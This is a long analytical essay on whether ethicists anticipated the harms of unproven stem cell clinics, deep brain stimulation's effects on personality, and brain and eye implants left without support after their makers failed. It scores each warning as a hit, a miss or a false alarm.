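The clinics that came to worry regulators had little connection with embryos or cloning. A typical one is the California Stem Cell Treatment Center, described in the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024). Its doctors remove fat by liposuction, dissolve the tissue with enzymes, spin out the fat cells and filter the rest. This leaves a mixture of debris and many kinds of cell, including some stem cells. They inject the mixture, drip it into a vein or have the patient inhale it. They advertised it for dozens of conditions, including arthritis, Alzheimer's disease, cancer and erectile dysfunction. The clinic typically charged $8,900 for one treatment and $41,500 for a package of twelve, and called this "patient-funded investigational research".

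The bioethicist Leigh Turner and the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler made the first thorough count of such businesses in the United States in *Selling Stem Cells in the USA* (2016). They searched the internet for advertisements and found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. Knoepfler (2016) wrote in *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry* that these numbers were "way beyond the predictions of most researchers and policy makers".

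*The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) reports that 1,480 US businesses were selling unproven stem cell treatments at 2,754 clinics by March 2021. Better searching explains part of the increase over earlier counts, but many of the businesses had announced that they had recently opened. About 85% claimed to relieve pain. Others offered help with autism, paralysis or Alzheimer's disease, and 23 targeted children. Only 56 listed their prices, and the median was $4,000. Most sold cells from the patient's own marrow or fat, or from umbilical cords and other birth tissue, and only three advertised embryonic stem cells.

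Three of the patients had macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. A clinic injected cells from their own fat into both their eyes on the same day. Ansari, Kuriyan and Albini (2017), in *Unproven stem cell therapy for macular degeneration*, report that before the injections, vision in each patient's better eye was between 20/30 and 20/50, good enough for most daily tasks. Nearly all the eyes then developed scar tissue and detached retinas. A year later, after several operations, vision in the patients' better eyes ranged from 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness, to no perception of light. Patients at two other clinics also had detached retinas after treatment.

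Embryonic cells had done better in the same disease. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for unmet need in neovascular age-related macular degeneration* describes a regulated trial in which surgeons placed a patch of retinal cells, grown from embryonic stem cells, under the retinas of two patients. Over a year, one patient gained 29 letters on an eye chart and the other gained 21. A trial of two patients is weak evidence of how well a treatment works, but the source of the cells was a poor guide to the treatment's safety.

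Other patients have died or developed tumours. Technology Networks' *ISSCR Calls for Adherence to Recent Guidelines* reported on a boy who developed tumours of the nervous system after injections of supposed neural stem cells. His parents had taken him to Moscow for treatment in the early 2000s. *Multiorgan failure with fatal outcome after stem cell tourism* describes a patient who died after an unproven treatment.

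### Did anyone warn of the clinics in time?

The best-known early warning came in December 2008 from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body. Its task force, with members from 13 countries, wrote guidelines for turning research into treatments. O'Reilly (2009) reports in *Guidelines target stem cell medical tourism* that the task force accused a growing number of foreign clinics of "exploiting patients' hopes".

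This warning came after the trade had begun. ISSCR's *Patient Handbook on Stem Cell Therapies* (2008), published with the guidelines, says that businesses were already selling unproven therapies around the world. Bioethics Today's *New Stem Cell Guidelines from ISSCR* mentions a blog post from that April, also written in response to existing websites, about companies selling bogus treatments to dying people. Turner dates the first American sales to nearly two decades before 2021, and the boy's treatment in Moscow was just as early.

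But the guidelines came before the American boom. In *The FDA and the US direct-to-consumer marketplace* (2018), Knoepfler and Turner found that the number of new American stem cell businesses with websites at least doubled each year, on average, between 2009 and 2014. Regulators who read the guidelines in 2008 therefore had some time to act. They knew that such clinics existed and how the clinics attracted patients. However, the guidelines' attention to clinics abroad may have made the trade look like a foreign problem.

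Blackburn and Rowley's caution about adult stem cells came closest to an earlier warning. It undermined the science that the clinics later used in their advertising, but they were worried about research funding and public debate and did not write about patients paying for injections.

The FDA came closer to anticipating the problem. In January 2001 it published rules that divided human cells and tissues into three classes by risk. It would regulate heavily processed cells as drugs, which need clinical trials. Lightly processed ones would only have to meet rules against spreading infection. Tissue that a surgeon removes and puts back in the same patient during one operation would be exempt. The agency foresaw that processed cells might be dangerous, but not that an industry would present its product as exempt.

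### The clinics in court

The California doctors argued that they were practising medicine, which the states regulate, and that their mixture, like a vein graft, was not a drug. They also claimed the exemption for a single operation in cases where they removed the fat and injected the mixture on the same day. A federal trial judge agreed with them in 2022.

On 27 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Federal law defines a drug as any article intended to treat disease, and the doctors' advertising showed that intent. The exemption did not apply because the doctors removed fat and put back something different, a concentrate of selected cells. Another appeals court had ruled in 2014 that a mixture containing stem cells from patients' bone marrow or joint fluid was a drug, and ISSCR's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Lower Court, Reinforces FDA’s Authority*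 notes a similar ruling in 2021. On 14 October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the doctors' appeal, according to its docket for *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025).

The FDA's powers are therefore fairly clear, but it has used them sparingly. It gave businesses a grace period until 2021 to find out whether their products needed approval. Turner found that few did so and that many new businesses opened in the meantime. During the grace period, the agency sued a few companies, sent 14 formal warning letters and wrote to about 400 other businesses. It is still sending warnings. FDA's *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), a letter of 14 August, told an Arizona company that its umbilical cord products were unapproved drugs.

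### States that loosen the rules

As the clinics lost in court, they gained support in state legislatures. Since 1 July 2025, Florida has let doctors use stem cell treatments that the FDA has not approved for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain. Florida Statutes' *Stem cell therapy* (2025) requires doctors to disclose this lack of approval in their advertisements and to get written consent. The cells must come from an accredited facility and be alive after thawing, but the law does not require evidence that the treatment works.

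Wyoming's law, in force since 1 July 2026, covers a patient's own mesenchymal stem cells, which are found in fat and bone marrow. Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 31, Senate* (2026) also lets laboratories multiply the cells before use, as the business that lost in 2014 had done. According to Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Stem Cell Freedom Act* (2026), the state medical board may not discipline doctors for using or promoting the therapy, and patients may not sue those who perform it properly. The bill passed unanimously, K2 Radio reports. Tennessee went further in May 2026 by letting doctors use unapproved stem cell therapies for anything within their scope of practice, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2586* (2026).

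Supporters say such laws protect patients. Eric Barlow, who sponsored the Wyoming bill, told Cowboy State Daily in *Wyoming Lawmaker Pushes ‘Stem Cell Freedom Act,’ Challenging FDA* (2026) that it would assure patients "a certain standard of treatment". He has a fair point about clean facilities and honest consent forms, but it is harder to see how limits on lawsuits protect anyone but the doctors. Critics of the Florida law told Mullin that it invites physical and financial harm. A state's permission also doesn't override federal law, as Knoepfler argues in *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026), so a doctor who follows the state's rules may still be breaking the FDA's.

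Some states have resisted. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1214* records that the governor vetoed a similar bill on 19 June 2026, saying it would allow costly treatments that federal law does not permit. California, Washington and Vermont have passed consumer protection laws for stem cell patients.

Elsewhere, governments are mostly tightening the rules. India's government told doctors in September 2026 that they may use stem cells in routine care only for conditions on an approved list, according to IANS's *Govt issues advisory to regulate stem cell therapy* (2026). In July, China's health commission had warned against illegal sellers of "anti-ageing" stem cell injections, as reported in Legal Daily's *干细胞治疗必须由具备资质的专业医疗机构开展* (2026). *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* reports that enforcement by regulators in Australia and Canada noticeably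 reduced the trade there.

### Did the embryo dispute crowd out the patients?

One explanation for the late warning is that ethicists overlooked patients because they were occupied with arguments about embryos. The timing gives this some support, since the ISSCR published guidelines for embryonic stem cell research in 2006 but none for treatments until 2008. Florida's law also shows how concern for embryos can take the place of concern for patients. It includes a commitment to "ethical standards that respect the sanctity of life" and makes it a felony to treat anyone with cells from an aborted fetus or embryo, but it lets doctors sell injections that nobody has shown to work.

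The timing of the boom counts against the idea that the embryo dispute distracted people from the clinics. By 2009 reprogramming had made the dispute much less heated, and President Obama had lifted Bush's limits on funding. That should have left people more time for the clinics, but the trade grew fastest over the next five years, and the FDA did little. Clinics also flourished in countries such as China and Panama, where embryos had never dominated politics in the same way.

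Hype probably did more damage than distraction did. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes how scientists and patient groups campaigned for funding by promoting every type of stem cell as promising, and how clinics exploited the publicity from the mid-2000s onward. Opponents of embryo research had their own reason to praise adult cells. Both camps told patients that cures were coming, but they were slow to arrive. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* also attributes the clinics' growth to this gap between expectations and progress.

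Defenders of the dispute reply that it pushed scientists to find an alternative, and Yamanaka's account is some evidence for this. He told *The New York Times* in 2007 that he had once looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic, thought of his daughters, and decided there must be another way. The President's Council had also described reprogramming as a promising alternative in 2005.

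But scientists had other reasons for wanting reprogramming, above all to give patients cells their bodies would not reject. Thomson pointed out in 2007 that both teams had depended on earlier research with embryonic stem cells, which showed them what a pluripotent cell looks like and how to grow one. A complete ban on embryo research might therefore have delayed iPS cells. The dispute probably helped bring them about, but only because the disputed research continued.

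### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning injures the children it produces | NBAC, 1997 | Undecided |
| Research cloning leads to cloned babies | President's Council and Bush, 2002 | False alarm |
| Demand for eggs leads researchers to exploit women | President's Council, Bush and Norsigian, 2002 | Hit, narrowly |
| A celebrated scientist invents his results | No prominent warning | Miss |
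| Businesses sell unproven injections that injure patients | No prominent warning before the trade began | Miss |

NBAC was probably right that cloning would endanger children, since cloned animals often die before or soon after birth. But nobody has tested the warning on a child, and the commission probably deserves little credit for preventing births that may have been impossible anyway.

The prediction that research cloning would lead to cloned babies was a false alarm. Britain provides the best test, because in 2001 it allowed research cloning under licence and banned reproductive cloning. No cloned baby followed. The test is weaker than it might have been, because cell reprogramming soon left few scientists with a reason to clone embryos.

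The warning about eggs came true in Hwang's laboratory, but the national market it predicted never developed. The failure to predict the clinics is the most serious one here, because they have treated many thousands of people and are still opening. Predicting them would have required no knowledge of cell biology, since people have always sold false cures to the desperately ill.

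## Deep brain stimulation and the fear of changed personality

Ethicists wrote little about the stem cell clinics until the trade was under way. They paid much more attention to deep brain stimulation (DBS), which treats patients with electrical pulses from wires in the brain. Many warned that it might change a patient's personality, or even that the patient might no longer be quite the same person.

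### How the treatment works

A surgeon implants thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them by wires under the skin to a pulse generator in the chest. A clinician then adjusts the strength, length and frequency of the pulses. Patients can switch the device off and a surgeon can take it out, whereas older operations for the same diseases destroyed brain tissue permanently.

By 2018 about 150,000 people had received deep brain stimulation (DBS). *Beyond Innovation* lists it as an approved treatment for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions), and as an experimental one for depression, anorexia and addiction.

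Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Patients become slow, stiff and shaky. Drugs that replace dopamine help, but in time they may stop giving steady relief or cause side effects that patients cannot bear. Doctors then consider DBS. *How Does Deep Brain Stimulation Change the Course of Parkinson's Disease?* averages the results of controlled trials. Compared with drugs alone, DBS roughly halved the time each day when patients' drugs had worn off and improved their quality-of-life scores by about 24%. It also let doctors cut drug doses by more than a third.

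There are good reasons to expect deep brain stimulation to affect the mind. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the brain's circuits for movement. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain that circuits for emotion and self-restraint run alongside, so the current may spread to them. They add that patients may find it hard to live with a brain implant, and that a sudden recovery can strain a marriage or disrupt a career.

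Doctors had seen such effects early on. One team reported in 1999 that stimulation had made a patient acutely depressed for a time, and in 2003 another described a manic episode. These problems usually stopped soon after doctors changed the settings.

### The electric doll

Ethicists warned about more than changes in mood. Some invoked Phineas Gage, the American railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod shot through his skull in 1848. Others made narrower claims. In 2010 the philosopher Marya Schechtman argued that a patient literally remains the same person after DBS, but may struggle to fit the treatment into their life story.

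This debate mixed together separate worries about personality, autonomy and authenticity. Suppose a cautious man starts gambling after surgery. His personality has changed in at least one respect. He and his wife may well disagree about whether he still controls his actions, which is a question of autonomy, and whether the gambler is the "real" him, which is a question of authenticity.

Much of the alarm drew on a French study of 29 Parkinson's patients by Michael Schüpbach and his colleagues. In 2006 the team published two articles in English, subtitled "a distressed mind in a repaired body?" and "the doctor is happy, the patient less so?" Patients said in interviews "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll", and ethicists quoted the second remark for years.

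Schüpbach's team presented the remark as a sign of altered body image, meaning that the patient was uneasy about having hardware inside the body. In 2013 the philosopher Françoise Baylis instead used it to support the idea that DBS can threaten agency, a person's capacity to act for themselves. Her defenders argue that people act through their bodies, so the two kinds of unease are hard to separate. That is true in general, but it doesn't tell us what this patient meant. To find out, someone would have to check the full interview or ask the patient.

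The study's figures are less dramatic than the quotation. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues point out in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) that only six of the 29 patients talked about how the device related to their bodies, and three had trouble accepting it. One of the three came to accept the device after she made an artwork from her chest X-ray. De Haan's team found no such alienation among its own patients, who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. One of them compared the device to a new hip that people forget is artificial.

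Swiss patients and carers interviewed for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* were not troubled by the device either. One man cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person. Some women in a Korean study, *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women* (2025), did find the implant distressing, because of the scar and the bulge of the battery under the skin.

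### Counting the evidence

In 2018, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen examined how much evidence supported the warnings. For *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, they assessed 1,535 articles, looking for changes in personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They sorted the evidence into first-hand, second-hand and third-hand. First-hand evidence came from researchers who had interviewed or examined patients themselves.

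Gilbert and his co-authors found 64 first-hand studies. Of these, 43 did not support a direct link between deep brain stimulation and personality changes, and 13 were marginal or described a single case. The remaining eight covered 168 patients in total. The number of theoretical papers kept growing, and Gilbert and his co-authors called the result a bubble.

None of the eight studies had a control group, so it is hard to tell whether the electrodes caused the changes. Parkinson's disease itself often brings depression, anxiety and apathy. Dopamine drugs can make people gamble, overspend or become hypersexual, and cutting the drugs after surgery can leave them apathetic.

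Gilbert and colleagues also cited EARLYSTIM, a controlled trial in which patients without stimulation had more psychiatric adverse effects than patients with it. The trial assigned 251 fairly young patients to DBS plus drugs or to drugs alone and followed them for up to two years, according to *Parkinson's disease with early motor complications*. The result suggests that people may blame electrodes for problems that come from the disease or the drugs. But it doesn't isolate the effect of stimulation, because doctors also cut medication by 39% in the DBS group and raised it by 21% in the other, according to *Earlier Intervention with Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*.

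Reported rates of personality change also depend on who is asked. In a 2015 study by Lewis and colleagues, 6 of 27 patients (22%) thought their personality had changed after DBS, but 10 of 23 carers (43%) thought the patient's had. Patients may fail to notice changes in themselves, or carers may be describing strain from a changed marriage.

### The case for the ethicists

Anke Snoek, Sanneke de Haan and two colleagues wrote the fullest defence of the identity debate. They agreed that the evidence was thin, but argued that Gilbert's team had not shown the danger to be small. Their main criticism concerned the 43 studies without a direct link. The review did not describe these studies, so readers could not tell whether researchers had asked the patients about their sense of self. Researchers who record tremor and mood in a trial would probably miss a patient's feeling of being a stranger at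 home.

The search terms made this worse. A doctor who sees a patient become reckless after surgery will write "hypomania" (a milder form of mania), so a search for "autonomy" or "authenticity" will miss the doctor's paper.

Snoek's group also criticized the review for comparing the 168 patients with the roughly 150,000 who had received DBS and concluding that reported changes were extremely rare, when nobody had asked the rest. In an earlier interview study by Gilbert, 47% of patients had described some self-estrangement, and Snoek's group noted that the same rate among all patients would mean about 70,500 people. This figure is no more reliable, since a small group of interviewees may not be representative, but it shows how little anyone knew about the true rate.

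They also argued that rare harms still matter. People will think harder about a drug with a 1% risk of blindness than about one with a 1% risk of brief diarrhoea. Even if only a few patients lost their sense of who they are, that would justify serious ethical work.

They also doubted that questionnaires could settle the matter. When they asked patients whether they had "changed as a person", some took this to mean their behaviour and said yes, while others took it to mean their values and said no. A scale that records only the yes or no would mix up these two findings. They wanted interviews and philosophical analysis first, so that researchers would know what to measure. They thought ethicists should speculate where no data exist yet, because an ethicist's job is to think ahead of the technology.

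Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accepted that the changes were relatively rare. They advised caution about the finding on unstimulated patients, which they called an isolated result, and doubted that controlled trials could always identify the cause.

Switching the stimulator on and off can help show whether the current changes a patient's personality directly. If the personality changes while the tremor stays the same, the current is probably responsible. But in many patients, the tremor improves and they feel different when the current is on, and both effects disappear when it is off. The current could have changed these patients directly, or relief from the disease could have. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group of patients who had recovered just as well without DBS. Such patients are scarce,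 since doctors usually offer DBS when other treatments have failed.

Pugh's group did not think this mattered much, because a patient who feels estranged needs help whatever the cause.

Philip Mosley and his colleagues replied with new evidence from ten Parkinson's patients who developed behavioural or psychiatric symptoms after DBS. Three of them had no psychiatric history. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrode, which is good evidence that the current played a part. One patient warned that "woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". Yet none of the ten thought they had become a different person, and some felt that DBS had brought back a younger, livelier self that the disease had taken away.

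### The harm of a false warning

In *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) answered their critics. They conceded that their search terms had limits and said they had never meant to rank ethicists below scientists. But they maintained their main point, that nobody should claim DBS *causes* personality changes without experiments that can show it. They wrote that patients' own accounts are valuable but cannot establish a cause.

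They also argued, against Pugh's group, that the cause matters. If stimulation is responsible, doctors may be able to steer the current away from the wrong circuits. If the cause is a cut in medication or the shock of recovery, the patient needs different help. They added that on-off tests can mislead, because months of stimulation may alter the brain in ways that persist after the device is turned off.

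The most serious charge from Gilbert's team was that patients who read that DBS might turn them into another person may delay or refuse the operation, and go on living with symptoms it could have relieved. If the fear rests on unsupported claims, the people who made those claims "bear great responsibility" for the result. The team recommended an "agnostic view" until better evidence arrived.

This warning is fair but speculative. It came with no count of patients who had turned down DBS for this reason, and the evidence on how frightened patients are is mixed. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review from October 2025, says that candidates often worry about unwanted effects of the electrodes. But *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* reports a study of 11 patients and their carers, interviewed before surgery and nine months after it. Few seemed aware that personality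 change was a risk, so too little warning was the more likely problem for these families.

### What later studies found

In 2021, Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research on Parkinson's patients and found "very little evidence" that basic traits, such as extraversion or anxiety, change after DBS. Most studies found no change or contradictory results. They found somewhat better evidence that patients got back to work, hobbies and friends. But most samples were small, and only one study was a randomised trial.

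Even a good trial can miss a rare effect. If DBS drastically changed one patient in a hundred, a trial with 120 stimulated patients would have about a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of including no such patient.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* (2021) followed 55 patients for six months after surgery. Impulsive and compulsive behaviour became clearly worse in 27% of them and clearly better in 29%. These changes nearly cancel out on average, although they affected over half the patients. The study had no comparison group, so some patients might have changed without surgery.

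Two studies from 2025 did compare DBS with other treatments. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 DBS patients to look back at how they had changed. They asked the same of 15 patients with a pump that delivers dopamine drugs to the gut and requires no brain implant, and of a close relative of each patient. Of the DBS patients, 12 said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of their relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. But 11 of the 15 relatives of pump patients also reported more anxiety or instability.

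The scoring exaggerates the changes too. Each trait had eight to ten items, and the researchers counted a trait as changed if the total was even one point above or below zero. The DBS patients were also looking back over about four years, during which their disease had probably got worse.

Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, gave personality tests to 23 people with Parkinson's disease treated with DBS, 23 treated with drugs only and 23 without the disease. The DBS group was less extraverted than the drug group but otherwise similar. The people with DBS had been ill for an average of 17 years, against about 9 in the drug group, and nobody had tested them before surgery, so the lower extraversion could come from the longer illness.

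Both studies point to lower extraversion, which deserves testing in a study that measures personality before treatment and follows similar patients with and without DBS. For now, most specialists seem fairly unconcerned. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, calls changes in personality and identity "typically mild, transient, and manageable".

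### The score

The warnings are hard to score because few include an estimate of how many patients would change, by how much or for how long. "DBS may alter the self" is true even if it happens to only one person in 150,000, but a reader who sees the claim repeated in many papers, next to the electric doll and Phineas Gage, will think such changes are much more common. The cause is just as unclear, since the same change can come from the current, the disease, the drugs or the recovery.

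| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation makes some patients manic, reckless or unlike themselves | Ethicists, from the mid-2000s | Hit, narrowly |
| DBS commonly causes drastic changes of personality | Ethicists who invoked Phineas Gage | False alarm |
| DBS disrupts patients' sense of who they are | Schechtman, 2010 | Undecided |
| Exaggerated warnings keep patients from a useful treatment | Gilbert and colleagues, 2020 | Undecided |

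The warnings had only limited success as predictions, because doctors had published cases of depression and mania before most of the ethicists wrote. The ethicists deserve some credit for asking what such episodes mean for consent and for families.

Only the strongest version of the warning was a false alarm. Small studies can miss subtle or rare effects, but if changes like Gage's were common, researchers would have found them by now through personality tests and relatives' reports. Many ethicists never made so strong a claim, and Schechtman's more careful warning remains unresolved because so few researchers have asked patients about it.

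## Brain and eye implants left without support

While ethicists debated whether electrodes could change a patient's personality, the companies behind some patients' implants ran out of money. An implant may stay in the body for decades, longer than many young companies last. During that time it needs spare parts, new batteries or software, and staff who know how it works.

### Second Sight

The California company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people who had lost their sight to retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. A small camera on the user's glasses sent video to a processing unit worn at the waist, which reduced the picture to a pattern of 60 dots. The glasses beamed this pattern to the implant, where electrodes stimulated the retina many times a second, and the user saw rough shapes in black, white and grey. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, said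 in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that he could see the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing and stay between them.

The system cost about $150,000, excluding surgery and training, according to the BBC's *Bionic eyes*. On its website, the company promised improvements "without the need for additional surgery". More than 350 people received its implants.

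In 2018 Second Sight began testing Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly and could also help people with damaged eyes or optic nerves. In July 2019 it wrote to Argus II users that it would stop making the device but would support them as before for years. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff, 80 of 108 people according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. It sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves, but did not tell the users.

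Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, was looking forward to a software upgrade when he heard rumours about the company. He phoned his vision therapist, who told him that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs and that he would not get the upgrade. Other users found out when they had a medical problem and nobody at the company answered the phone. Jeroen Perk's processing unit broke in November 2020, and he could see nothing. He considered having the implant removed, but then found spare parts through other patients and doctors.

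Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris first reported the story in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in February 2022. After they started asking questions, Second Sight wrote to users that it still had some spare glasses and processing units. But nobody can repair or replace the implant itself. If it fails, the user has to leave it in the eye or have another operation to remove it. Leaving it in can interfere with other medical care. When Doerr's doctor wanted an MRI scan to look for a possible brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether the scan would be safe.

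Some people lost their artificial sight for reasons other than the company's collapse. Barbara Campbell's implant stopped working in a New York subway station in 2013, seven years before the layoffs, and never worked again. Other users had their implants removed because of eye injuries or because they saw too little with them. Byland, who had worked with the company's engineers for years, thought they had done their best until the funding ran out.

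### Losing a device that works

Second Sight's users kept devices that nobody would service. In other cases, people had to give up a device that was still helping them. NeuroVista, which was testing an implant that predicted epileptic seizures, became insolvent in August 2013, according to *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, 2024). One participant, whom ethicists call Patient R, had her implant removed against her wishes. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had lost "a part of me". She was confused, disoriented and anxious afterwards, according to *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025).

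The earlier Dobelle project had much in common with Second Sight. From about 1975 to 2005, it placed electrodes on the visual cortex of blind people and connected them to a camera. *The ethics of explantation* (Hansson, 2021) reports that some participants learned to find their way or detect objects with the device, and felt a profound loss when it failed or the study ended. They had paid up to $200,000 to take part.

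People in trials of experimental implants generally have no guarantee that they can keep a device that helps them, as Lázaro-Muñoz, Pham and colleagues note in *Post-trial access in implanted neural device research*. Health insurers often refuse to cover a device that regulators have not approved, and sponsors may pay only for the study. In one trial of deep brain stimulation for depression, participants who had improved could keep the implant only if they paid for it themselves or found a donor. The project would pay for removal or a rechargeable battery. According to an article that Hansson quotes, most sponsors do not cover even that.

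An implant's maker may go bankrupt or drop a working device because of a licensing dispute or a change of strategy. Okun and colleagues call this "shelving" and point out that it is legal, even when a company buys a technology to block it.

Support may also depend on one or two researchers. Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, describe trials in which only the engineers who built a device can update its software. These engineers may go unpaid for this work after the trial, and the user has no one to call if they retire or move away.

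Losing an implant can be physically dangerous too. Vooijs and colleagues found reports of a few Parkinson's patients who nearly died after surgeons removed their brain stimulators.

A trial can stop without abandoning its participants, however. Researchers should stop if a device proves useless or unsafe. In that case, Okun and colleagues ask only that researchers warn participants of this possibility beforehand, tell them when it happens and help them find other treatment.

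### Who saw it coming

In 2009 Joseph Fins, an American doctor and ethicist, proposed a principle of non-abandonment in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*. He argued that once a trial participant has an implant, the investigators and sponsors owe that person continuing care and must cover its costs. In a passage that Hansson quotes, Fins called it "a breach of professional ethics to do otherwise".

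Parts of this idea were older. Since 2000 the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, has addressed what participants should receive after a trial, though the debate over this was largely about drugs, such as HIV treatments tested in poor countries. In 1993 a group of orthopaedic surgeons complained about a "fashion trade" in artificial joints, in which makers launched new models almost every year and quietly withdrew the ones that turned out worse. The Dobelle project had ended four years before Fins wrote, so the harm he wanted to prevent had already happened at least once.

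The subject reached more widely read journals about a decade later. Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues wrote about continued access to experimental brain implants in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2018. In 2019 Sierra-Mercado and colleagues discussed the removal of such implants in *Neuron*, and Hendriks and colleagues reviewed researchers' duties after trials in *JAMA Neurology*.

All of this concerned research, but most of Second Sight's users had received a product that regulators had approved, outside any trial, so Fins's principle did not cover them. A duty to pay also does little for patients if the company that owes it is bankrupt.

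Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg called the affair "unsurprising" in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, because makers of other "smart" products also stop supporting them, and some of those products then stop working. Hindsight makes this easier to say, but people had seen it happen to ordinary gadgets long before 2020.

### Seven articles out of 734

Okun's group of doctors, ethicists, engineers and patients, which formed after a Royal Society meeting in September 2023, produced the best-known figure on how much attention the problem received. The group searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for eight pairs of terms, such as "abandonment" with "deep brain stimulation", and judged seven of the 734 results relevant.

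The 734 articles are the results of a keyword search, so they do not show that 99% of the literature on implants ignored abandonment. A single pair of terms, "abandonment" and "neuromodulation", produced 414 of them, and none of the terms covered access after a trial. The seven articles do not include the 2018 article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, even though its first author belonged to the group and the group cites it elsewhere in the same paper.

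Other searches found many more publications, but on a different subject, the removal of implants. Hansson selected about 110 articles on the ethics of removing implants of all kinds. Vooijs and colleagues found 100 publications on removing implants from the brain and spinal cord, 20 of them ethical analyses. Most of the 100 publications were medical, and 83% reported removals because of complications such as infection. A patient whose implant is removed because of an infection has not been abandoned.

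Only three of the seven articles appeared before Second Sight's layoffs: the one by Fins, one on the cost of infections and one on whether deep brain stimulation is reversible. This suggests that few people were writing about abandonment by name before then, though a single search may have missed ethicists who described it in other words.

The group also proposed a definition. It counts any one of these failures as abandonment:

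- The people responsible do not tell patients, when they consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that there are none.
- They do not provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
- They do not deal with immediate needs, such as an infection or a device that needs reprogramming.
- A trial fails, the consent process had not covered continued access, and the organisers make no reasonable effort to help those who benefit keep the device.

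Second Sight probably abandoned its users under the second test. But a company without money could use the word "reasonable" to argue that it did what it could.

### Who should pay after a trial

Interviews and other studies with participants suggest that a consent form gives them little protection. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) says that people in trials of deep brain stimulation may have trouble remembering what they heard about maintenance or removal. When they sign the form, they may be thinking mostly about relief from their symptoms.

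Zhao and Lin add that even a participant who remembers everything cannot know in advance what it is like to depend on an implant. They argue that researchers should not treat an earlier agreement to have the device removed as final, and should ask again once the person has lived with it. They would also have participants decide separately whether to leave a study and whether to give up the device.

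Researchers disagree about how much they owe participants. A group of clinicians and ethicists argued that researchers need not pay to remove an implant if the cost would make the research unsustainable. Hansson replies that participants have a right to leave a trial, and that nobody should start one without enough money to honour that right. He seems right about removal, a single operation that a sponsor can budget for. Lifelong support is harder, and Higgins and colleagues find no consensus on how much of it investigators, sponsors, insurers and others should provide.

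Suppose, with invented numbers, that support costs $5,000 a year and a user keeps an implant for 20 years. A company would have to set aside $100,000 for each user, two-thirds of the price of an Argus II. Many small companies could not afford that, and their devices would never reach patients. But if one company in ten fails, a shared fund that pays only for supporting the failed companies' users would need at most about $10,000 per implant. The Australian experts whom Higgins and colleagues brought together suggested a central fund for costs the public health system does not cover. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues want researchers and insurers to study insurance against a sponsor's bankruptcy.

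Hansson also proposes treating an implant that does the work of an organ as part of the patient's body, so that nobody can take it away. That would have helped Patient R, but it would not have helped Perk, who needed a new processing unit.

### Rules for trials, but few for products

Ethics committees approve trials before they begin, so they could require a plan for what happens afterwards. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked 11 Dutch committees how they had reviewed trials of neural implants. Only three committees answered, and their answers covered 29 trials. They had discussed removal in 8 of these trials and access after the trial in 12.

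The committees often saw no need to discuss later access to brain or spinal stimulators, because patients could keep using them in ordinary care. They paid more attention to the two trials of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands or speech. One committee objected to a plan to remove an implant after a year, saying this conflicted with the Declaration of Helsinki. In another trial, participants learned about their options only after it ended. Eight committees were silent, so nobody can say how typical these cases are.

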